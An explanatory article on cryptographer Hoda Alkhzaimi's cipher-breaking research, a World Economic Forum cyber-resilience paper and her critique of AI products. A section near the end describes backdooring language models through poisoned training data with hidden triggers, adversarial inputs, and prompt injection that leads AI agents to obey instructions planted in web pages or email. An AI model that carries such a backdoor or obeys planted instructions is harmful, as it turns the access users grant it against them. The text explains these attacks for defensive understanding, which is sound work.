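# Hoda Alkhzaimi on cybersecurity and AI security policy

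## Alkhzaimi's career and her work on breaking ciphers

Hoda Alkhzaimi (also spelled Al Khzaimi) is an Emirati cryptographer and university administrator at New York University Abu Dhabi (NYUAD). She trained in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, which cryptographers use to measure how secure a cipher is. In 2016 she became director of NYUAD's Center for Cyber Security. She has also co-chaired the Global Future Council on Cybersecurity, an expert group of the World Economic Forum, which holds the yearly Davos meeting.

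Most people now come across her name through policy. She was a lead author of a 2024 Forum white paper on cyber resilience, and she spoke about AI on a Davos panel in 2025. She probably appeals to organizers because of her unusual mix of experience, which includes publishing attacks on ciphers, working in state investment and advising companies.

### Education and posts

Alkhzaimi grew up in Fujairah, on the UAE's eastern coast. In *Fighting off threats with NYUAD cyber security director Hoda Al Khzaimi*, a 2017 profile in The National, she said that she began university in medicine, decided it was not her calling, and switched when she found that UAE University offered information security. She later took a doctorate at the Technical University of Denmark. According to the university's *Block Cipher Cryptanalysis*, the project ran from November 2010 to March 2015, with the cryptographer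 Lars Knudsen as main supervisor. She also holds a master's degree in cryptology from Grenoble, a master's in international business law and an executive MBA.

Her work before NYUAD is harder to establish. When NYU Abu Dhabi announced her appointment in October 2016, it said she had held research posts in cyber security and cryptology for ten years and had headed a research and development department in "numerous national initiatives" in the UAE. The World Economic Forum's December 2025 biography, *Hoda Al Khzaimi*, says she spent the first 12 years of her career in sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money. Both accounts could be true, since a state fund may well run research programs, but neither names the funds or the initiatives, so they don't show what she did there.

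In *Crisis 2030*, an interview with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy about four years into the job, Alkhzaimi said the center had brought in lawyers, social scientists and economists because she did not regard cyber security as a purely technical problem. She also founded EMARATSEC (Emerging Advanced Research Acceleration for Technologies, Security and Cryptology), a research center at NYUAD. The Milken Institute's *Hoda Al Khzaimi*, a 2023 speaker biography, lists her as EMARATSEC's founder and director and as co-chair of the Forum's cybersecurity council. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dr Hoda A Al Khzaimi* puts her time as co-chair at more than six years.

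Alkhzaimi almost certainly no longer directs the Center for Cyber Security, though official sources conflict. NYU Abu Dhabi's *News and Announcements*, the center's own news feed, lists Ozgur Sinanoglu, a specialist in hardware security, as director on January 1, 2026. Yet *Hoda Alkhzaimi*, a profile at NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, still listed her as director in August 2026. In May 2026, the heading of her Abu Dhabi faculty profile, NYU Abu Dhabi's *Hoda Al Khzaimi*, listed two other posts, but the text below it still described her as director. That text matches her older biographies nearly word for word, so it is probably out of date.

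It is unclear when she handed over the directorship. The World Economic Forum still listed her as a director of the center in April 2025, but by December its biography of her no longer mentioned the post. That biography uses "emeritus" only for her former ambassador roles in networks for women in technology, so it does not support the title "director emeritus".

Her two university posts as of May 2026 are therefore research assistant professor and associate vice provost for research translation and entrepreneurship. The second job, which she already held in April 2025, involves turning research into companies and industries. The last dated listing of her as director of EMARATSEC is also from April 2025. In December 2025 the Forum described her as a current co-chair and member of its Global Future Councils, without naming the councils.

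### How a block cipher works, and what counts as breaking it

Alkhzaimi's published attacks are on block ciphers, which encrypt data in fixed-size blocks with a secret key, usually by repeating a simple step called a round. One round offers little protection, so designers rely on repetition to mix the message and the key until no usable pattern remains. Each extra round takes more time and power.

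Cryptanalysts usually start with a version of the cipher that has fewer rounds and see how many they can break. An attack counts if it finds the key faster than trying every possible key, or if it reliably distinguishes the cipher's output from random data. If the best attack reaches 20 rounds of a 32-round cipher, the other 12 are its security margin.

That margin gets thin in lightweight cryptography, which serves devices with very little computing power, such as the radio tags on goods. In *A Cryptanalysis of PRINTcipher* (Leander, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2011), Alkhzaimi and her co-authors observed that designers in this field were competing on efficiency. The designers used less familiar constructions and cut the margin as far as they could.

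### The analysis of SIMON

SIMON is a family of lightweight block ciphers that the US National Security Agency released in June 2013. Alkhzaimi and Martin Lauridsen published *Cryptanalysis of the SIMON Family of Block Ciphers* the same year.

The cipher splits each block into a left and a right half. In every round it feeds the left half x into the function

f(x) = (x rotated by 1 AND x rotated by 8) XOR (x rotated by 2)

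and combines the result with the right half and a round key, again by XOR. Then the halves swap places. Rotation moves every bit to the left, with bits that fall off the end returning on the right. XOR gives 1 when two bits differ, and AND gives 1 only when both bits are 1.

Alkhzaimi and Lauridsen used differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and follows the difference through the cipher's rounds. XORing the unknown key into both messages leaves the difference unchanged because the key is the same for both. Rotation only moves the difference, which leaves the AND operation as the only source of uncertainty.

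Take the smallest version, with 16-bit halves, and number the bits from 0 at the right. Suppose two inputs to f differ only in bit 0:

- The rotation by 2 carries the difference to position 2, so the outputs always differ there.
- The rotation by 1 carries it to position 1, where the AND pairs it with bit 9 of x. If bit 9 is 0, the AND gives 0 for both messages and the difference disappears. If bit 9 is 1, it survives.
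- The rotation by 8 carries it to position 8, where bit 7 of x decides in the same way.

The attacker does not know bits 9 and 7, so each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There are four possible output differences (bit 2 alone, bits 1 and 2, bits 2 and 8, or bits 1, 2 and 8), each with probability 1/4.

Suppose a path through several rounds starts with two messages that differ only in bit 0 of the right half. In the first round, the left halves are equal, so the difference moves to the left half with certainty. In the second round, f turns the difference in bit 0 into a difference in bit 2 alone with probability 1/4. In the third, it turns bit 2 into bit 4 alone, again with probability 1/4, for a total of 1/16. But the earlier difference in bit 0 also returns from the other half, so the left halves now differ in two bits. Those two bits affect four AND operations, so the fourth round has probability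 1/16, which reduces the probability of the whole path to 1/256.

This multiplication limits the attack. A 32-bit block allows about four billion different messages, so the attacker cannot expect to see a path that is much rarer than one in four billion. The limit is somewhat looser because many paths can lead from the same starting difference to the same final one, and their probabilities add up.

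To get the key, the attacker guesses parts of the last round keys, undoes those rounds and checks whether the predicted difference turns up more often than it would by chance. Wrong guesses mostly give noise. Liu and Yang (2020) point out in *Quantum Key Recovery Attack on SIMON Block Cipher* that four consecutive round keys are enough to work out the whole key in the smallest version of SIMON.

Alkhzaimi and Lauridsen's differential attacks covered between half and three-fifths of the rounds, depending on the version. Other researchers soon attacked more rounds. The table compares the pair's results with later attacks, which Liu and Yang collected for the three smaller block sizes and Anand, Maitra and Mukhopadhyay (2020) collected for the two larger ones in *Grover on SIMON*. Neither group claims that its list is complete.

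| Block size (bits) | Full rounds | Alkhzaimi and Lauridsen, 2013 | Later attacks listed in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 16 | 21 |
| 48 | 36 | 18 | 24 or 25 |
| 64 | 42 or 44 | 24 | 30 or 31 |
| 96 | 52 or 54 | 29 | 35 |
| 128 | 68, 69 or 72 | 40 | 46 |

Where two or more figures appear, they depend on the length of the key.

The later attacks are far from practical. The best one in Liu and Yang's list against the version with a 64-bit block and a 128-bit key takes about 2<sup>120</sup> steps, compared with 2<sup>128</sup> for trying every key, and it needs more than half of all possible message blocks. As of 2020, two years after the International Organization for Standardization adopted SIMON for radio tags, Anand and colleagues knew of no successful attack on the full number of rounds in any version. Later work could have changed that.

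Alkhzaimi and Lauridsen made an early measurement of SIMON's security margin but did not break the cipher. Such measurements are an ordinary and useful part of cryptanalysis, and other researchers have since improved on this one.

### The attack on PRINTcipher

Her earlier paper with Gregor Leander, Mohamed Ahmed Abdelraheem and Erik Zenner has the more striking result. They attacked PRINTcipher, a lightweight cipher for printed circuits that Knudsen, her supervisor, helped design. They broke all of its rounds, though only for some keys. The previous best attack covered less than half of them.

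The smaller version encrypts 48-bit blocks in 48 rounds, using the same key in every round. Leander and colleagues found that, with certain weak keys, one round turns any message with particular values in 16 specific bit positions into another message with the same values in those positions. Because every round uses the same key, those 16 bits still have the same values after all 48 rounds.

In the paper's notation, the fixed part of a round is a function E, and a round with key k turns x into E(x + k), where + stands for XOR. Suppose E maps the shifted set U + c onto U + d, where U is a subspace (a set that XOR never leads out of) and c and d are constants. Then any key of the form k = u + c + d, with u in U, gives

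E((U + d) + k) = E(U + c) = U + d

and the set U + d comes back to itself. The authors called this an invariant subspace attack. PRINTcipher does mix a counter into each round to make the rounds differ, but the counter touches only bits that the pattern leaves free.

About 2<sup>52</sup> of the 2<sup>80</sup> possible keys are weak, or one in 268 million, so someone who picks a key at random is very unlikely to get one. Fewer than five chosen messages are enough to reveal that a key is weak, because random output would match the 16-bit pattern only once in 65,536 tries. The proposed repair is to spread the counter over a few more bits, which needs no extra hardware.

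The result matters beyond PRINTcipher because it shows how multiplying probabilities, as in the SIMON example, can give the wrong answer. That method assumes that the rounds behave independently and that nearly all keys behave alike. In PRINTcipher, a suitably chosen pattern of differences survives with probability 2<sup>-16</sup> under a weak key, whether the cipher has two rounds or 48, and with probability zero under the other keys. Adding rounds, the usual remedy, therefore doesn't protect a user with a weak key. Other cryptographers later generalized the technique, which is still a standard tool. Alkhzaimi was the third of the paper's four authors.

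### Later technical work, and the sources for her policy views

Her faculty profile lists the security of drones, aircraft and space systems among her current interests. The abstract of her 2024 talk, *The Future of IoT Security*, proposes using machine learning to detect attacks on connected devices and designing new lightweight ciphers for them. She asks for ciphers that minimize computation "yet maximize security margins". PRINTcipher shows how hard it is to achieve both. The abstract describes no experiment or results, so it is best read as a research agenda.

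Researchers at the Center for Cyber Security have attacked AI systems directly. In 2024, for example, they presented a changing image patch that hides people from camera-based detectors. Their work is not evidence that Alkhzaimi wrote any of the center's AI research. Her technical authority rests mainly on her work on ciphers, so her claims about AI need separate support.

Alkhzaimi has expressed her policy views publicly mostly in speech. In the Geneva interview, she speaks loosely and in her own words, contrasting attacks that take seconds with standards that take three years to write, without giving a source for either figure. For the World Economic Forum's *Cybersecurity 2023* (2023), a short video, the Forum's staff summarized her argument that security by design, or building protection into a technology from the start, should be mandatory. Newspaper articles mix quotations from her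 with the reporter's paraphrase. The 2024 white paper is the fullest written statement, but she and Gretchen Bueermann were its lead authors and the Forum published it, so its statements cannot safely be treated as her personal opinion unless she has made them elsewhere.

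## Her case for systems that survive attacks

In 2023, according to the World Economic Forum's summary of her video, Alkhzaimi wanted security by design to be compulsory. The white paper she co-led a year later describes it as "no longer sufficient". The paper recommends resilience by design, which means assuming that some attacks will succeed and building systems that keep their main functions and recover quickly.

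Alkhzaimi has clearly endorsed resilience by design, but it's less certain whether she would dismiss her earlier position, security by design, as firmly as the white paper does. In the paper's press release, the World Economic Forum's *New Report Calls for Global Action to Drive Cyber Resilience* (2024), she speaks in favor of "embedding resilience by design principles" and doesn't criticize the older approach. In The Innovator's *The Case For Designing A Resilience-By-Design Cybersecurity Strategy*, Jennifer Schenker reports that Alkhzaimi considers security by design insufficient, but the wording is so close to the white paper's that Schenker may have taken it from there.

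### The white paper and its evidence

The World Economic Forum's *Navigating Cyber Resilience in the Age of Emerging Technologies* came out in Dubai on October 16, 2024, during a meeting of the Forum's expert councils. Alkhzaimi co-led the paper with Gretchen Bueermann of the Forum's Centre for Cybersecurity. The other contributors were twelve experts from government, insurance, banking, business schools and security companies such as Check Point and Palo Alto Networks. The disclaimer refers to "a collaborative process", but the paper has no account of who wrote what or how the group settled disagreements.

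The paper also has no survey, experiment or analysis of past attacks. Its 25 endnotes cite mostly consultancies, market forecasts and official publications, with a few academic articles. Its three case studies cover the company Schneider Electric, the UAE and Singapore, and each has a contributor from the company or a government body in the country concerned. None describes how a system held up in an attack. The paper is best read as an argument by experienced people, with little data to support it.

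### How resilience by design would work

Alkhzaimi's case starts from the premise that nobody can prevent every attack, supported by a forecast of more than 32 billion connected devices by 2030. A simple calculation, not part of her argument, shows why the number of devices matters. Suppose a network has 10,000 devices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a break-in during the year. If the risks are independent, the chance that every device escapes is (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 37%, so an attacker gets in somewhere in nearly two years out of three. Halving the risk for each device still leaves a break-in about two years in five.

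The white paper spreads its method over several chapters and never sets it out as one procedure. In order, and with an invented water company that wants AI software to run its pumps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Sort the technology. Critical technologies are the ones a country already depends on, and the authors want immediate spending to protect them. Emerging technologies are still in development or early use and mostly attract research money. The classes overlap.
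2. Assess the risk. The company works out which new ways in the software creates, whether its staff have the skills to deal with them, and how much of the business depends on the pumps.
3. Design for continued operation. Engineers might keep manual controls, so that water still flows with the software switched off.
4. Monitor. Someone, or some program, watches for pump commands that no operator would give.
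5. Respond and recover. Staff follow an incident plan that they have already rehearsed, and restore the software from a clean copy.
6. Learn. The company finds out how the attacker got in and changes the design, which means going back to the risk assessment.

The list understates how much learning depends on monitoring. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, addressed this on the same Davos panel as Alkhzaimi in January 2025. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Cutting through Cyber Complexity* (2025), he warned that data from industrial equipment disappears unless its owner has arranged to collect it beforehand. After a refinery explosion, the owner might never know whether the cause was an attack, poor maintenance or a contractor's mistake.

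### When faster recovery beats fewer attacks

The white paper doesn't work out whether money is better spent on stopping attacks or on recovering from them. A simple formula helps:

expected yearly loss = successful attacks per year × (fixed cost per attack + days of outage × cost per day)

As a hypothetical example, suppose the water company suffers two successful attacks a year. Each costs $100,000 to investigate and repair, and stops the pumps for five days at $200,000 a day. The expected annual loss is 2 × ($100,000 + $1,000,000), or $2.2 million. The company can afford either to halve the number of successful attacks or to cut each outage to one day.

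Suppose instead that the attackers mainly steal customer records. The fixed cost is $1 million per attack, and the outage costs only $20,000 a day. The expected loss is the same, but the best use of the budget changes.

| Spending | Loss if attacks mainly stop the pumps | Loss if attacks mainly steal records |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Half as many successful attacks | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
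| One-day outages | $0.6 million | $2.04 million |
| Both, at twice the budget | $0.3 million | $1.02 million |

Faster recovery reduces losses more than preventing attacks does when the percentage cut in outage time, multiplied by the share of the loss that comes from outages, is bigger than the percentage cut in attacks. For the stopped pumps, faster recovery reduces the loss by 80% × 91%, or about 73%, compared with 50% from fewer attacks. For the stolen records, it reduces the loss by 80% × 9%, or about 7%. So resilience is a strong strategy for a pipeline or a power grid and a weak one for a database of secrets.

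Each kind of spending also makes the other less valuable. Halving the attacks on the pumps saves $1.1 million if the company does nothing else, but only $300,000 once it can recover in a day.

Another argument for resilience, which the table doesn't show, is that spending on recovery has a more predictable effect than spending on prevention. A company can time its own recovery in a drill, and it probably knows what a lost day costs. It has a much poorer idea of how many attacks will succeed next year, or how many a new security product will stop. But an average is a poor guide to the rare attack that could bankrupt the company, and preventing that attack may be worth more than the formula suggests.

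### The Schneider Electric case

The most concrete case study is of Schneider Electric, an industrial technology company that uses generative AI to help its programmers write code for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run factory machines. A mistake in that code could damage equipment. Before the company deploys any new digital product, staff from several departments check that it complies with regulations such as the EU AI Act, meets "secure by design" requirements, and is set up securely. If it handles sensitive personal data, they also assess the effect on privacy.

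These look like sensible controls, but nearly all of them are security by design. The company feeds lessons from past incidents into its plans, which fits the learning step. But the white paper describes no attack that the controllers survived, gives no recovery time, and doesn't compare the AI's error rate with that of human programmers. The example shows that a large company can run a careful approval process, but it provides very little evidence about resilience.

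### Weak points in the argument

The paper still supports security by design. Its proposed measures include "establishing security by design and default as standard practice", and it calls for regulations that promote both security by design and resilience by design. One recommendation even explains resilience by design as building security into every stage of development, which is close to the usual definition of security by design. In effect, the paper keeps the old requirement and adds recovery to it. That is more sensible than the "no longer sufficient" slogan, though less of a "paradigm shift" than the introduction promises. The paper may be softer than the 2023 video on compulsion, since it asks regulators to "promote" security by design, where Alkhzaimi had wanted a mandate.

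Officials also mix resilience with built-in security. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called for urgent investment in resilience, saying that "tech on the cheap" had left organizations open to AI that finds and exploits old weaknesses (NCSC's *Cyber chief*, 2026). Those weaknesses come mostly from a failure to build in security.

Sorting technologies into critical and emerging causes more trouble. The white paper lists AI and quantum computing as critical. Schenker's account of Alkhzaimi's view in The Innovator calls both emerging, and gives semiconductors, new materials and new kinds of energy generation as examples of critical technologies. The white paper is itself inconsistent, since its summary opens by calling AI emerging. Both texts allow the categories to overlap, so this is not quite a contradiction. But sorting is supposed to be the first step, and it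 decides whether a technology needs protection now or more research. If AI can go in either category, sorting doesn't tell the water company which one AI needs. The company would do better to skip the label and ask what would happen if the software failed.

Lee gave more or less the same advice at Davos. In the Digital Watch transcript, Lee complains that security teams start with the security work they want to do, when they should ask "what do you actually need the system to do". A pipeline company needs its pipeline running again, whatever vulnerabilities its software has. Lee had seen companies skip that question and spend 95% of the budget on the website and nothing on the equipment that earns the money.

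Lee's question also provides a way to measure resilience, which the white paper lacks. The paper devotes a chapter to measurement and recommends balanced metrics, standard methods, good data and regular review. It suggests counting incidents and economic outcomes, but gives no way to tell whether one system is more resilient than another. A specific requirement would make that possible, and without one, any vendor can call its product resilient. For example, if the water company must restore 80% of its supply within four hours of losing the pump software, it can test this by switching the software off one quiet night.

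The white paper wrongly states that investment in emerging technologies grew from about $4 billion in 2018 to more than $3.2 trillion "today", and Schenker repeats the claim. Its endnote cites two reports by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, and the larger figure matches the earlier one, *Technology and Innovation Report 2021*. In that report, $3.2 trillion is a forecast for 2025 of the market for 11 technologies, not investment in them. The starting figure, also a market size, is $350 billion, which makes the growth about ninefold rather than 800-fold. UNCTAD also warns that some of the estimates may be over-hyped and that there may be considerable double counting, because a connected device that uses AI can be counted under both AI and connected devices.

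The source of the $4 billion figure is unclear. UNCTAD's chart puts the gene-editing market at $3.7 billion in 2018, so someone may have mistaken one technology's figure for the total, but that is a guess. The case for resilience doesn't depend on the number, but an error this large in a paper by fourteen experts suggests that nobody checked the figures carefully, and the others are worth checking before repeating them.

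### Stolen data and replaceable ciphers

The white paper's warning about quantum computers is a good test of the argument because it describes a problem that no recovery plan can fully fix. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today. The white paper says attackers are already copying encrypted data and storing it until such a machine exists, a tactic it calls "steal now, decrypt later", but it gives no example. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) made the same claim in December 2026.

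A company that can restart a pump after an attack still can't take back a copied file. Changing the encryption afterward protects only what it sends from then on. A file sent in 2028 may need to stay secret for ten years. If an attacker copies it, and someone builds a quantum computer that can break its encryption before 2038, the secret is lost. In the earlier formula, the outage share of this loss is zero, so only prevention helps. Digital signatures are less of a worry, since a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery. An organization that replaces its signature method before such a computer exists loses little.

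One preventive measure is post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The white paper classes it as emerging, but that label is already dated. Most web servers and browsers now support ML-KEM, the US standard for agreeing on secret keys, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). The white paper also says that cryptographic systems must keep operating securely "even under attack", but doesn't explain how. One practical answer, strongly supported by events in late 2026, is cryptographic agility, which means designing a system so that its owner can swap one method for another without rebuilding everything.

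On November 30, the AI company Anthropic published results that its Claude models had found about lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the encryption relies on the difficulty of problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given spot. ML-KEM and its companion for signatures, ML-DSA, use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. Anthropic's main result is a quantum attack that exploits that structure.

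CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, several of whom saw the work in advance, explains how far the attack extends. These lattices are built from components of size n. If the number of components is fixed, the attack's running time grows as n<sup>O(log n)</sup>, so making the components bigger adds much less security than cryptographers had believed. But the two standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components. Even against their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, which is infeasible and vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. The panel expects someone to improve the attack, but it took some comfort from Anthropic's other results, which strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure.

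NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. By then the older methods looked like the more pressing problem. The day before, three US agencies had announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies didn't name the methods, and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a great deal of internet traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA's guidance doesn't say so. But the discovery itself is apparently real. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the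 British cyber security centre's chief technology officer, called it new and valid and said it was separate from Anthropic's work.

So within four days there was new doubt about some of the old methods and a long-term question about their replacements. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a similar case from July, in which its researchers used Claude to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. No system in use depended on HAWK, but the result shows how suddenly a promising design can lose its appeal. An organization that can change its cryptography easily doesn't need to guess which method will fail next.

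The official advice mostly supports this approach. CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that their owners can replace any one scheme quickly. There is less agreement about speed. NIST wants organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, while Britain's centre, responding only to the lattice results, had advised them to keep to existing timelines, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. Ryan adds that people who already use the new standards should leave them alone for now, because a botched change of keys is a bigger risk than the attack.

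Agility has to be built in from the start, which is consistent with Alkhzaimi's 2023 position. The NSA warned that buyers who purchase equipment without quantum-resistant protection may have to replace the hardware later. That will be hardest for the very cheap devices she worked on as a cryptanalyst. If a radio tag has a cipher like PRINTcipher built into its circuit, changing the cipher probably means throwing away the tag.

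## Her criticism of AI products and the attacks on AI she warns about

Engineers have a harder time knowing what to fix in a corrupted AI model than in a system with a broken cipher, where they at least know which part to replace. The model's behavior comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. The World Economic Forum's 2024 white paper lists three attacks on such models (data poisoning, model manipulation and adversarial attacks) but defines none of them.

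### Tampering with the data, the model or the input

Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data to change its behavior. The damage happens before the model goes into use, and the model can still pass every ordinary test because the bad behavior may appear only after a rare phrase, known as a trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has little hope of finding it by trial, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> four-word phrases, roughly the number of possible 62-bit keys.

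In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

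If an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents rather than, say, 1% of the data, bigger models are no harder to poison, and the poisoned documents are harder to find. But gibberish is a mild harm, and 13 billion weights is small for a commercial model. The experiment doesn't show whether so few documents could make a large model write subtly faulty code, or whether the extra training that companies do before release would remove the effect.

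Model manipulation is the vaguest of the white paper's terms. It most naturally means changing the model after training, by altering its weights or replacing the whole file. A buyer can catch a swapped file by comparing its digital fingerprint with the one the developer published. That check fails if someone tampered with the developer's own copy, or once the buyer trains the model further, since training legitimately changes the weights.

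In an adversarial attack, the attacker crafts an input that makes a trained model give a wrong or harmful output, without changing its training data or weights. Suppose a very simple image detector multiplies each of 100,000 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If a typical weight is 0.001, changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the total by only 0.00001. Changing every pixel by that much, each in the direction that pushes the total toward the wrong answer, moves it by 1, which may be enough to turn "person" into "no person". A human would see the same picture as before. Real networks are more complicated but have the same weakness. The patch that researchers at Alkhzaimi's former center used to hide people from cameras was a visible version of this attack.

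With AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, the crafted input can be a sentence in a web page or email that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The damage depends on what the agent can access. Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging service Signal warned at a February 2026 panel that agents such as OpenClaw can access a user's entire file system and online accounts (Digital Watch, *AI Meets Cybersecurity Trust Governance & Global Security*, 2026). He did not give a success rate for such attacks.

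### AI in the attacker's hands

The World Economic Forum paper also warns that criminals can use AI to write phishing messages, produce deepfakes (faked video or audio of real people) and automate exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). These attacks usually target a person or an ordinary computer. The paper mostly keeps them separate from attacks on AI models, but its introduction lists deepfakes among the things that can manipulate AI algorithms. The Forum's own summary of the paper, *5 cybersecurity risks posed by emerging technology* (Torkington, 2024), wrongly gives "AI-driven phishing" as an example of an adversarial attack. The mistake matters in practice because hardening a company's AI model does not protect an employee who believes a fake phone call from the boss.

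The paper is also inconsistent about how much concern its examples warrant. It introduces them as worst cases that are "highly unlikely", but under AI it calls deepfakes and large-scale social engineering "a rising threat". Its only source for the AI examples is another Forum publication, the *Global Risks Report 2024*.

"Highly unlikely" now looks wrong, at least for deepfakes. In September 2026, Dubai's cyber chief publicly warned people about AI deepfake scams (Abigael, 2026, *Dubai cyber chief urges public to be vigilant over AI-powered deepfake threat*). The advice was to agree on a "safe word" with family and friends. This is quite a good defense because the word is a shared secret, like those used in cryptography, so it works however convincing the fake is, provided no scammer overhears it.

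Evidence on automated exploits supports the same conclusion. *Caution* (2026), a digest from New York University's Center for Cybersecurity, lists *Lowering the Bar*, a study of language models as a "copilot" for people who attack hardware. As the study's title suggests, the main fear is that more people will be able to carry out existing kinds of attack; new kinds are a lesser worry.

### What she said at Davos

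Alkhzaimi directs her criticism mainly at the companies that sell AI. She made it most fully on January 22, 2025, at a Davos panel called "Cutting through Cyber Complexity". The journalist Katie Drummond moderated, and the other speakers were Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister; Óscar López, Spain's minister for digital transformation; Jay Chaudhry, who founded and runs the security company Zscaler; and Robert Lee of Dragos.

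Drummond asked her about AI after citing a Forum survey in which 66% of organizations expected it to affect cybersecurity that year. (Digital Watch's summary attributes the figure to Alkhzaimi, but the transcript shows that Drummond cited it.) Alkhzaimi replied that commercial growth was driving AI and that companies were giving the public a technology that is "30% reliable". She said people then made this seem normal by calling hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact, "amazing and poetic and artistic". Researchers were trying to make algorithms less biased and more responsible, she said, but they moved more slowly than companies racing to be first to market.

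The transcript appears to be machine-generated. It gives the Malaysian minister's name as "Minister Sinkto", for instance, so Alkhzaimi's exact words are less certain than her general meaning.

She had been making a similar case for over a year. At the Dubai Future Forum in November 2023, according to Gulf News' *Are we ready for a future with AI*, she said it worried her that developers could push algorithms "to a mass level" while trust in them was still low. She said she had noticed this while testing algorithms for different users, but described no tests. This was probably the session that Dubai Future Foundation's *Prof. Hoda Alkhzaimi* lists as "Through the Looking Glass: Are We Ready for the Age of AI?" Her later writing has covered other subjects, such as satellites in *Why cyber resilience in space is essential for economic security* (AlBlooshi, Al Khzaimi and Ahmad, 2025). The Davos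 remarks therefore seem to be her fullest public statement on AI products.

### Is AI 30% reliable?

She gave no source for the number, and no single number could be right, because a model that nearly always answers school arithmetic questions correctly may do badly when asked for a minor painter's middle name. She may also have meant 30% *un*reliable, which would be a much milder complaint.

Figures near 30% existed when she spoke. *Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2024) reports results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right, GPT-4o 38% and o1-preview 43%. But OpenAI built the test from questions that earlier models had got wrong, so it measures performance on hard trivia, not the share of everyday answers that are correct.

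Accuracy also hides something she would presumably care about, namely whether the model admits that it doesn't know. OpenAI published a striking comparison in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025):

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores slightly higher on accuracy but gives nearly three times as many false answers. Both models are old by December 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current products, but they show why "percent reliable" is a poor measure.

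Small error rates compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 98.8% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the job, it finishes a 100-step job with probability 0.988<sup>100</sup>, or about 30%. An agent that checks its own work will do better, which is a large part of why agents are useful.

Her standard is hard to reconcile with the World Economic Forum paper she co-led, which recommends AI that spots threats and "automatically deploy[s] countermeasures". If a network logs a million events a day, ten of them hostile, and a detector judges 99% of each kind correctly, it will catch nearly all ten but also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Automatic countermeasures would then hit about a thousand innocent events for every real attack. In her 2024 talk on connected devices, she gives machine learning the same job, but the abstract does call for "secure AI/ML components",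 which matters because an attacker can poison or fool a detector like any other model.

### Incentives, hallucination and bias

Her complaint about poetic hallucinations is hard to test because she named nobody who talks that way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, better explains why models remain unreliable, and it supports her wider point about incentives. The paper argues that the usual tests reward guessing. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure therefore gains by guessing, and developers who compete on test scores end up with models that guess.

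The researchers' remedy is to charge for mistakes. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a model with probability p of being right expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 75%, a mistake costs three points, and the model should stay silent unless it is more than 75% sure.

Her division between fast companies and slow, responsible researchers is too simple. OpenAI employees did much of this work, and Anthropic was a partner in the poisoning study. Some researchers at her own university want to fix the problem through engineering. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Fact-Checking the Future* describes Djellel Difallah's work on knowledge graphs, which are networks of verified facts. A model could consult a graph instead of guessing when the graph contains the relevant facts.

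Buyers are also partly to blame. According to ADMIN Magazine's *AI-Related Vulnerabilities Cited as Fastest-Growing Cybersecurity Risk in WEF Report*, 64% of organizations in the Forum's 2026 survey had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% a year earlier, but more than a third still had no such process.

Pascale Fung, an AI researcher at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, raised a more basic objection in Dubai in 2023. Fung agreed that companies had released models without the necessary testing but, according to Gulf News, added that releasing AI fully without testing is impossible because "we are all testers of this AI". Millions of users do find faults that no laboratory would, but this is a strange arrangement for a product that people already rely on. Alkhzaimi's position looks stronger wherever a fault can hurt someone who never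 agreed to test it.

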